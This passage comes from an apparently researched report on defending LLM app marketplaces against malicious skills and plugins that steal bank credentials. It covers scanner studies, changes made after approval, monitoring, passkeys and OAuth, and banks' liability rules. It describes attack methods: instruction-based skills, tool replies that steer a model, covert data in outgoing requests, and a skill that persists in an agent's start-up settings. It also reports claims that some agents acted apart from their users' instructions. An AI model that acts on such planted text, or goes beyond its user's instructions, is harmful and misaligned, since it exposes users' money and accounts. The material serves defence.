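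False alarms may be somewhat less common in practice. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as a demanding test of false alarms, and an average skill may look less suspicious. VirusTotal's figure is also uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms.

The same arithmetic explains an odd comparison in the study by Liu and colleagues. They report that 99.6% of their full process's alerts were correct, compared with at most 1.1% for the best method that only searched the files. But half the skills in the test set for the first figure were malicious, so even random flagging would be right half the time. The second figure almost certainly comes from a collection with far fewer malicious skills, so comparing the two figures does not show how much better the full process is.

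A second check on the flagged skills can remove most false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the imaginary scanner and made its mistakes independently, 94% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But when Guo and colleagues required three real scanners to agree, they caught only about 36% of malicious skills, although false alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6% of honest ones.

One reason is that the extra tools were made for other purposes. Some detect malicious software packages, and others detect instructions that an outsider has planted in data. Attention Tracker, one of the second kind, flagged every skill in the collection, malicious or benign. All skills consist of instructions, so detecting instructions doesn't help identify the malicious ones.

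A better second check uses different evidence, such as how a skill behaves when run in isolation. Liu and colleagues ran this check only on skills that a file search had already flagged, and one server processed the whole collection in about 72 hours. An operator could also start with a file search, then hold suspicious apps for human review instead of rejecting them automatically.

### What current scanners miss

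In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of attacks that work through instructions and 99.8% of those that work through code. These figures don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on instruction attacks. The weakness of Sentry's scanner is the number of legitimate skills it flags. Detection rates dropped more for other scanners, from 99.2% on code attacks to 74.8% on instruction attacks for AI-Infra-Guard, and from 96.5% to 83.1% for Cisco's scanner with a language model.

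VirusTotal scores much higher if an operator tests it only on past attacks. It caught 88% of the 703 real malicious skills in the collection, because most of them delivered known kinds of malware. But it caught only 9% of the 33 real skills whose main purpose was to steal credentials. Sentry's scanner caught 82% of those 33, Cisco's 73% and AI-Infra-Guard 61%. An operator concerned about stolen logins therefore has to check the results for credential theft as well as the overall score.

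Many of the actions malicious skills perform are also normal in legitimate ones. For example, a deployment tool needs to contact servers, while a tool that formats documents usually does not. Guo and colleagues conclude that a scanner has to check whether each action fits the skill's stated task.

SkillLite tries to do this with a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Ordinary programs first search the skill for sensitive actions, such as opening private files or bypassing the user's approval. The model then reads the main instructions and lists the abilities the skill should need for its stated purpose. Finally, it judges whether the skill has a good reason for each sensitive action.

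When Ou and colleagues simply asked the small model to judge each of the 157 real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues, it caught only 4%. With SkillLite's structure, the same model caught 74% and wrongly flagged 5% of 299 benign skills. In another test, removing the step that identifies the skill's purpose cut the detection rate from 96% to 29%.

The skills SkillLite still misses are mainly those whose sensitive behaviour seems to fit their purpose. It also can't detect behaviour that appears only when a skill runs, and in all three of its test collections it did worst on skills that contained no code. It could therefore easily miss the budgeting app's hidden routine, which is a sentence of plain English about account details in an app that is supposed to discuss accounts.

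Etteib and colleagues designed their two-model scanner to be cheap to run and to catch short malicious passages buried in long stretches of harmless text. The larger model judged only the five passages that the small model had selected from each skill. Running it on all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 for reading every skill in full.

In laboratory tests, when the small model kept ten passages, it included the planted attack in 20 of 21 malicious skills. The larger model failed to recognise many of these attacks, so the whole system caught only 12. A stronger model in its place could improve this result without changes to the rest of the system.

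Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of alerts on the live marketplaces were correct, excluding security-testing tools and the 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. If all the disputed skills were harmless, the figure would be 47%.

The scanner found 68 of the 82 disguised malicious skills that the reviewers confirmed, while the same judge found only 37 when it read each skill in full. But the 82 include only skills that at least one of these two methods flagged, so the true detection rates are probably lower. Reading in full caught some skills that the selection missed, mostly because a one-line installation command had not been separated from the text around it. The scanner also judges each skill alone, so it can miss a harmless-looking skill that has the agent install a second, malicious one.

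None of these tests included a budgeting assistant with a hidden request for bank details. The results show how well scanners find malicious skills in general, and scanners could be much worse at finding that routine.

### What a builder can change after approval

Approval applies to the app that the operator examined, and a builder can later change it. OpenAI treats different changes to a plugin differently:

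| What the builder changes | When users get the change |
|---|---|
| A skill or the plugin's description | After a new review |
| A tool's definition, or a new tool | After automated checks |
| The server's web domain | After the builder submits a new plugin and OpenAI approves it |
| What an existing tool returns, or how the server handles data | As soon as the builder makes the change |
| The contents of a page that the plugin displays | At once, or within about an hour |

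OpenAI scans the servers of published plugins every day. If a changed tool fails the checks, users keep the tool's old definition. But the scan covers only the definition, not the program behind it, and OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can find them.

The builder of the budgeting app could therefore submit an honest plugin and, once it is approved, have the exchange-rate server add a line to its replies about checking the account details when a payment goes missing. The skill and the tool's definition would stay the same, so the daily scan would find no change. The model should treat the reply as information, not an instruction, but Back-Reveal showed that a server's replies can steer a conversation without explicit orders.

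The pages a plugin displays are another weak point. A builder could replace an approved currency chart with a login form at the same address. This would break OpenAI's ban on collecting passwords, but OpenAI doesn't require a new review before users see the new page.

An operator could close this gap by running builders' server code on its own machines and reviewing every new version. Many firms would refuse, because their servers contain customer records or connect to private systems. A more practical step is to repeat the test conversations at unpredictable times, from accounts that look like ordinary users'. The operator should also repeat them when an app changes owner, since the new owner inherits the trust the old one earned.

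### Monitoring and user reports

Monitoring has an advantage over testing because real users supply the trigger. If an app has 10,000 conversations a day and its hidden routine starts in one of every 1,000, about ten users a day will set it off. An operator who inspects a random 1% of conversations will see a triggered one every ten days on average, after roughly 100 users have encountered the routine. Software that checks every conversation for requests for passwords and codes could raise an alert on the first day.

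Such software would read many private conversations, so it should show a reviewer only the messages that caused an alert. The operator can also monitor outgoing requests without reading the chats. Legitimate requests for exchange rates look much alike, so one with 40 extra characters would deserve attention even if nobody could decode those characters.

OpenAI says it reviews user reports and may investigate, restrict or remove a plugin. Reports work best when an app misbehaves openly. The budgeting app's victim would probably report the missing money to the bank rather than to OpenAI. Banks could ask fraud victims whether they had recently given their details to a chatbot, and pass the names of any apps to the platform operator. Several victims naming the same app would be much stronger evidence than one.

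### Removing an app and warning its users

The best public measure of how quickly a platform removes apps dates from September 2024. *GPTracker* reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone by September 25. The figure measures OpenAI's response to a list, supplied by researchers, of GPTs that broke many different rules. It doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would find an app that steals bank details without being given a list, or how it responds in 2026. Even two weeks is far too long to leave such an app up, since a thief can use a password within minutes.

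The registries that Liu and colleagues studied eventually removed or delisted all 157 malicious skills, after nobody had detected them for about three months. Delisting a skill doesn't delete installed copies. Guo and colleagues found one skill, project-init, that changed the agent's start-up settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Users therefore need instructions for cleaning their computers as well as notice that the skill was removed.

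A hosted app is easier to stop because the operator can disable it for everyone at once. The operator should also block the builder's server, which other apps may be using, and suspend the builder's account. Otherwise, the attackers can launch a replacement, as they did soon after OpenAI removed the fake "Plus 5.6" model. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to remove software at any time, including for security reasons.

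OpenAI's submission and review pages explain how builders learn of a decision and appeal it, but do not mention notifying a removed plugin's users or their banks. Other company policies may cover this. An operator that keeps records of outgoing requests could identify the users whose details probably reached the thief, and tell each one what was taken and when. Those users could then ask their bank to replace a card, change a password or end open sessions.

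The operator will often not know which bank a user has, and shouldn't share a conversation with the bank without the user's permission, so it could give the user a short incident report to pass on. The warning should appear inside the chatbot, because criminals already send fake emails in ChatGPT's name and would quickly copy a real warning email. Before disabling the app, the operator should save its instructions and outgoing requests. The operator never had the server's code, so these may be the only record of what the thief took.

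## Keeping bank credentials out of the conversation

Scanners, test conversations and limits on outgoing data can all fail against a careful builder. An operator can limit the harm from such a failure by ensuring that no app needs a reusable secret, such as a bank password, which works again for anyone who copies it. If honest budgeting apps can connect to a bank without one, the builder of a malicious app has no good excuse for requesting it, and the platform can treat any such request as a warning sign.

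This defence works even if nobody finds the hidden routine or guesses its trigger. But it requires banks to offer apps another way to access accounts, and in October 2026 US banks and the makers of AI agents were arguing about what that should be.

### What a thief gains from each credential

| What the thief gets | What the thief can do with it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Username and password | Log in, if the bank asks for nothing else, and try the same password on other sites | Until the customer changes it |
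| Password and one-time code | Log in once or confirm one payment | Minutes for the code, but possibly much longer for the access it opens |
| Card number, expiry date and validation code | Buy things online from shops that ask for no further confirmation | Until the bank blocks the card |
| Delegated access token | Whatever the customer allowed the app to do, often only reading balances and transactions | Minutes or hours, or months if the app can renew it |
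| The data from one passkey login | Nothing after that login | A single login |

Many banks require a one-time code as well as a password when someone logs in from a new device, so a password alone is less useful to a thief than it used to be. But a chatbot can ask for both. If the thief tries to log in while the victim is still chatting, the bank sends the victim a code, which gives the app a pretext to request it. The code soon expires, but by then the thief may have registered their own phone with the bank.

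EU rules make a stolen payment code less useful. For online payments, the code must be specific to the amount and the payee, so a code for paying a grocer €20 can't authorise a €2,000 payment to someone else.

Thieves can get card numbers in bulk elsewhere. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on criminals who allegedly used three open-source AI agents to break into at least 27 organisations. Two victims reportedly lost more than 600,000 card records in total. A thief who runs a budgeting app for months is probably after bank logins instead.

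### Delegated access, step by step

Delegated access usually relies on OAuth 2.0, an internet standard that lets one service grant limited permission to another. With a common safeguard called PKCE, it works like this:

1. The user presses a button to connect a bank account. The app creates a long random string, v, and calculates c = SHA-256(v). SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.
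2. The app sends the user's browser to the bank's own website, along with c and a list of the permissions it wants.
3. The user logs in there. The bank shows which firm is asking and what it would be able to see or do.
4. If the user agrees, the bank sends the browser back to an address that the app registered in advance, with a short-lived code that works once.
5. The app sends the code and v to the bank, which calculates SHA-256(v) and continues only if the result equals c. A thief who intercepted the code would not know v.
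6. The bank issues an access token, a string that represents the user's permission. The app includes it in each request, and the bank checks that the token is still valid and covers what the app is asking for.

The app never receives the password. The token can stay out of the model's input, because ordinary software can attach it after the model has written the request. The user can also cancel one app's access without changing the password.

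A malicious builder still gets whatever the user has agreed to share, which can be a lot. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Hong, its users can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. The builder of a dishonest app with the same permissions would learn where a victim banks and shops and where their income comes from, and could use these details to make a phishing call more convincing. In the US, an account number and the bank's routing number can also be enough to start a direct debit.

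With the basic kind of token, called a bearer token, the bank accepts a request from anyone who presents it. Stricter versions of the standard, written for finance, tie each token to a cryptographic key that only the app holds. This protects an honest builder whose tokens leak, but it doesn't help against a dishonest builder, who has the key.

Narrow permissions limit what a dishonest builder can do. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Hong reports that the assistants can analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades, but the customer has to approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A hidden routine could still recommend a bad investment, but it couldn't transfer the customer's money to a thief's account.

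### How a passkey login works

Delegated access begins with a login on the bank's website, so a thief can imitate that page to collect the password. Passkeys let the bank do without a password.

When a customer sets up a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys for the bank's web domain. The private key stays on the device or in the customer's encrypted password manager, and the bank stores the public key. At each login, the bank sends a random string called a challenge. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device then produces a signature as set out in WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys:

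signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ SHA-256(browser data))

The browser data contains the challenge and the address of the site the browser is actually on. The device data includes a code for the domain the passkey belongs to. The bank uses the public key to verify the signature, then checks that the challenge and the address are correct.

A customer who logs in with a passkey has no login secret to type into a chat, however persuasive the chatbot is. The browser won't offer the bank's passkey on a fake login page because the page has a different domain. The passkey signs a new challenge from the bank at each login, so a copied signature won't work at the next one.

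Many banks may keep passwords as a backup for customers who lose their devices. A malicious app can then ignore the passkey and ask for the password. The customer gets the full benefit of a passkey only if the bank stops accepting the password or requires much stronger proof along with it.

Passkeys also protect only the login. Malware can still steal the session token from the browser afterwards, and the program in the Positive Security attack ran inside a session that was already open. Someone who logs in with a passkey and then lets an agent control the same browser gives the agent access to that session without revealing any secret.

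None of this stops a customer who has been persuaded to pay. An app could falsely warn that the user's account is under attack and tell them to move the money to a "safe" one. The user would then log in at the real bank and approve the transfer. The bank can show the amount and payee on a screen that the app can't alter, which exposes a switched recipient but won't help someone who believes the story. A delay on large payments to new payees would give that person time to reconsider.

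### Sign-in windows and password bans

On a chat platform, the bank's login page should open in a separate window whose contents never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting outside tools to LLM apps, has supported this since November 2025. The protocol requires a server that needs a password or payment details to send the user to a web page instead of showing a form in the chat program.

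A malicious server could send the user to a fake bank page. The platform should display the page's domain clearly, and it could also keep a list of banks' real login domains and refuse to open any other domain as a bank sign-in. If an agent controls the browser, the platform should also pause the flow of screenshots and keystrokes to the model while the user logs in, although the agent will still have access to the logged-in session afterwards.

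OpenAI's ban on plugins that collect passwords or one-time codes supports this arrangement. A thief will ignore the ban, but it makes enforcement simpler because a reviewer who sees a budgeting app ask for a bank password doesn't have to decide whether the request is justified.

### Masking what users type anyway

Some users will still type a secret into the chat. The platform can search each message and replace any secret with a placeholder before the model receives it. If the platform waits until the app makes a tool call, the app may already have disguised the secret.

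Card numbers are the easiest to find because their last digit is a check digit set by the Luhn formula. Starting with the second digit from the right, the software doubles every other digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds the results to the remaining digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a dummy number that developers use for testing, the total is 30. About one in ten random numbers also passes, so the software should check the length and opening digits too. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger check, which only about one in 97 random numbers passes.

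Passwords have no such structure, so a detector has to rely on context, and detectors differ greatly in how well they find personal information in conversation. In their trial, Zhan and colleagues compared two programs with a human coder using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the share of cases in which the program and the human agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. An extractor based on a language model scored 0.82. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, scored 0.32, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

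The researchers were also looking for details such as hobbies and job titles, while tools like Presidio mainly look for items such as names, phone numbers and card numbers, so the comparison doesn't mean that Presidio would miss two-thirds of card numbers. It is better evidence that fixed patterns are not enough for free conversation, where a password would appear.

A platform could use both methods, running pattern checks on every message because they need little computing power, and having a language model look more closely whenever an app has asked for account details. Users can accidentally get past either check, for example by splitting a card number across several messages or uploading a photo of the card, so the platform has to check files and recent messages together.

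### Banks find AI agents in customers' accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 22 that major US banks were detecting unapproved AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their logins deliberately, which breaks most banks' rules. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or take actions that seemed independent of the user's instructions.

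The evidence for the more alarming claim is thin. Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources and gave no figures for the number of agents or any losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Mills' sources also said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. If so, an agent that appears to act independently may be following instructions the bank hasn't seen.

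The banks had already begun to act. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". Mills' sources said that Morgan Stanley had started blocking third-party agents, and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Bank of America then emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with outside services, including AI agents. It warned those who do that "you’re responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

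The banks have a good case against password sharing. A password lets an agent see everything the customer can see and make any payment the customer can make. The bank also has trouble telling an honest agent with a password from a thief with one. And if people get used to giving their bank password to helpful agents, a malicious app's request for it will seem normal.

Agent makers and their customers have a case too. People want help with their money, and bank executives told Mills they recognise this and need to find a middle ground. Most banks give outside services read-only access or are moving towards it, and apps such as Quicken use it for budgeting. But an agent that can only read an account can't pay a bill, so some customers will still be tempted to share a password. Banks may also have a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

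The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. JPMorgan told Hong that it blocks agents that obtain customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. Muse's connection through Plaid is meant to be this kind of sharing. Hong does not report that JPMorgan has cut off that connection, although Meta declined to comment on whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks imposed restrictions.

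Meta is also developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company. It sets out how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. This would address the banks' complaint that they can't tell agents apart, at least for agents that use it. A malicious agent with a stolen password could still pose as a human customer, so banks would have to keep looking for agents that don't identify themselves.

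### Do customers have a right to share their data?

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind open banking in the US, requires banks to give customers their financial data on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed detailed rules in 2024, and the largest banks were originally due to comply from April 1, 2026. Banking groups sued, and a federal court in Kentucky suspended the deadlines on October 29, 2025 (CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*). In April, the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) said the rule exists "on paper, but not in practice".

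The CFPB is now rewriting the rule. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on who may act as a customer's "representative" and how to handle fees for the data. A narrow definition of "representative" could leave agent makers with no legal right to the data, even when the customer wants them to have it. Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) reported that a proposal was under review within the Trump administration by August 2026. That month, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was also moving to lift the ban on banks charging outside firms for access.

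PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* sets out both positions on the 2024 rule. Opponents argue that Congress meant the data for consumers, not commercial firms, and that sharing it on a large scale puts it at risk. Financial technology companies and consumer advocates see the rule as a consumer right that promotes competition. High fees or a narrow rule could make delegated access expensive or unavailable and push apps back to asking for passwords, which would expose more credentials to theft.

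The EU's current payments directive, PSD2, requires banks to give licensed firms access to payment accounts when the customer consents. The maker of an AI agent can get a licence or work with a firm that has one.

### Who pays when money goes missing?

US law treats a defrauded customer differently from one who willingly shared a login. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose more. The regulation's official commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access through fraud, so these limits should cover the budgeting app's victim, even though they typed the password themselves.

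A customer who gives someone else access and permission to make transfers has much weaker protection. If that person exceeds that permission, then under the commentary the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary's examples are family members and co-workers, so it isn't clear how the rule applies to software, or to an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. Bank of America's warning is broadly consistent with the commentary when customers share access willingly. But as Keverenge points out, the warning doesn't override federal protection against genuinely unauthorised transfers.

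Regulation E generally doesn't cover customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves, because they authorised it. Customers may therefore be worse off if an app persuades them to send money than if it steals their passwords.

Under PSD2, EU customers normally lose at most €50 to unauthorised payments, but they can lose the full amount if they were grossly negligent. A bank could argue that typing a password into a chatbot was grossly negligent, and the outcome would depend on how convincing the deception was.

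EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for PSD2 on November 27, 2025. According to PYMNTS's *EU Wants PSPs and Online Platforms to Cover Fraud Losses*, banks and other payment providers would have to cover customers' losses if they lacked proper fraud prevention. Victims of spoofing, in which a criminal poses as the customer's own bank, would be entitled to a refund if they promptly reported the fraud to the police and the bank. The false message in the bunq demonstration would count as spoofing because it appeared to come from the bank, but a budgeting app that never pretends to be a bank might not.

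The final texts appeared on April 23, 2026, with formal adoption due by early summer, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). Most of the new regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, as Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains, so customers can't rely on it before 2028.

The deal also gives platform operators a financial reason to act. Payment providers that have refunded fraud victims can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. It's not yet clear whether this covers a directory of LLM apps. If it does, an operator that ignores a bank's report about a malicious budgeting app could have to pay for the thefts that follow.
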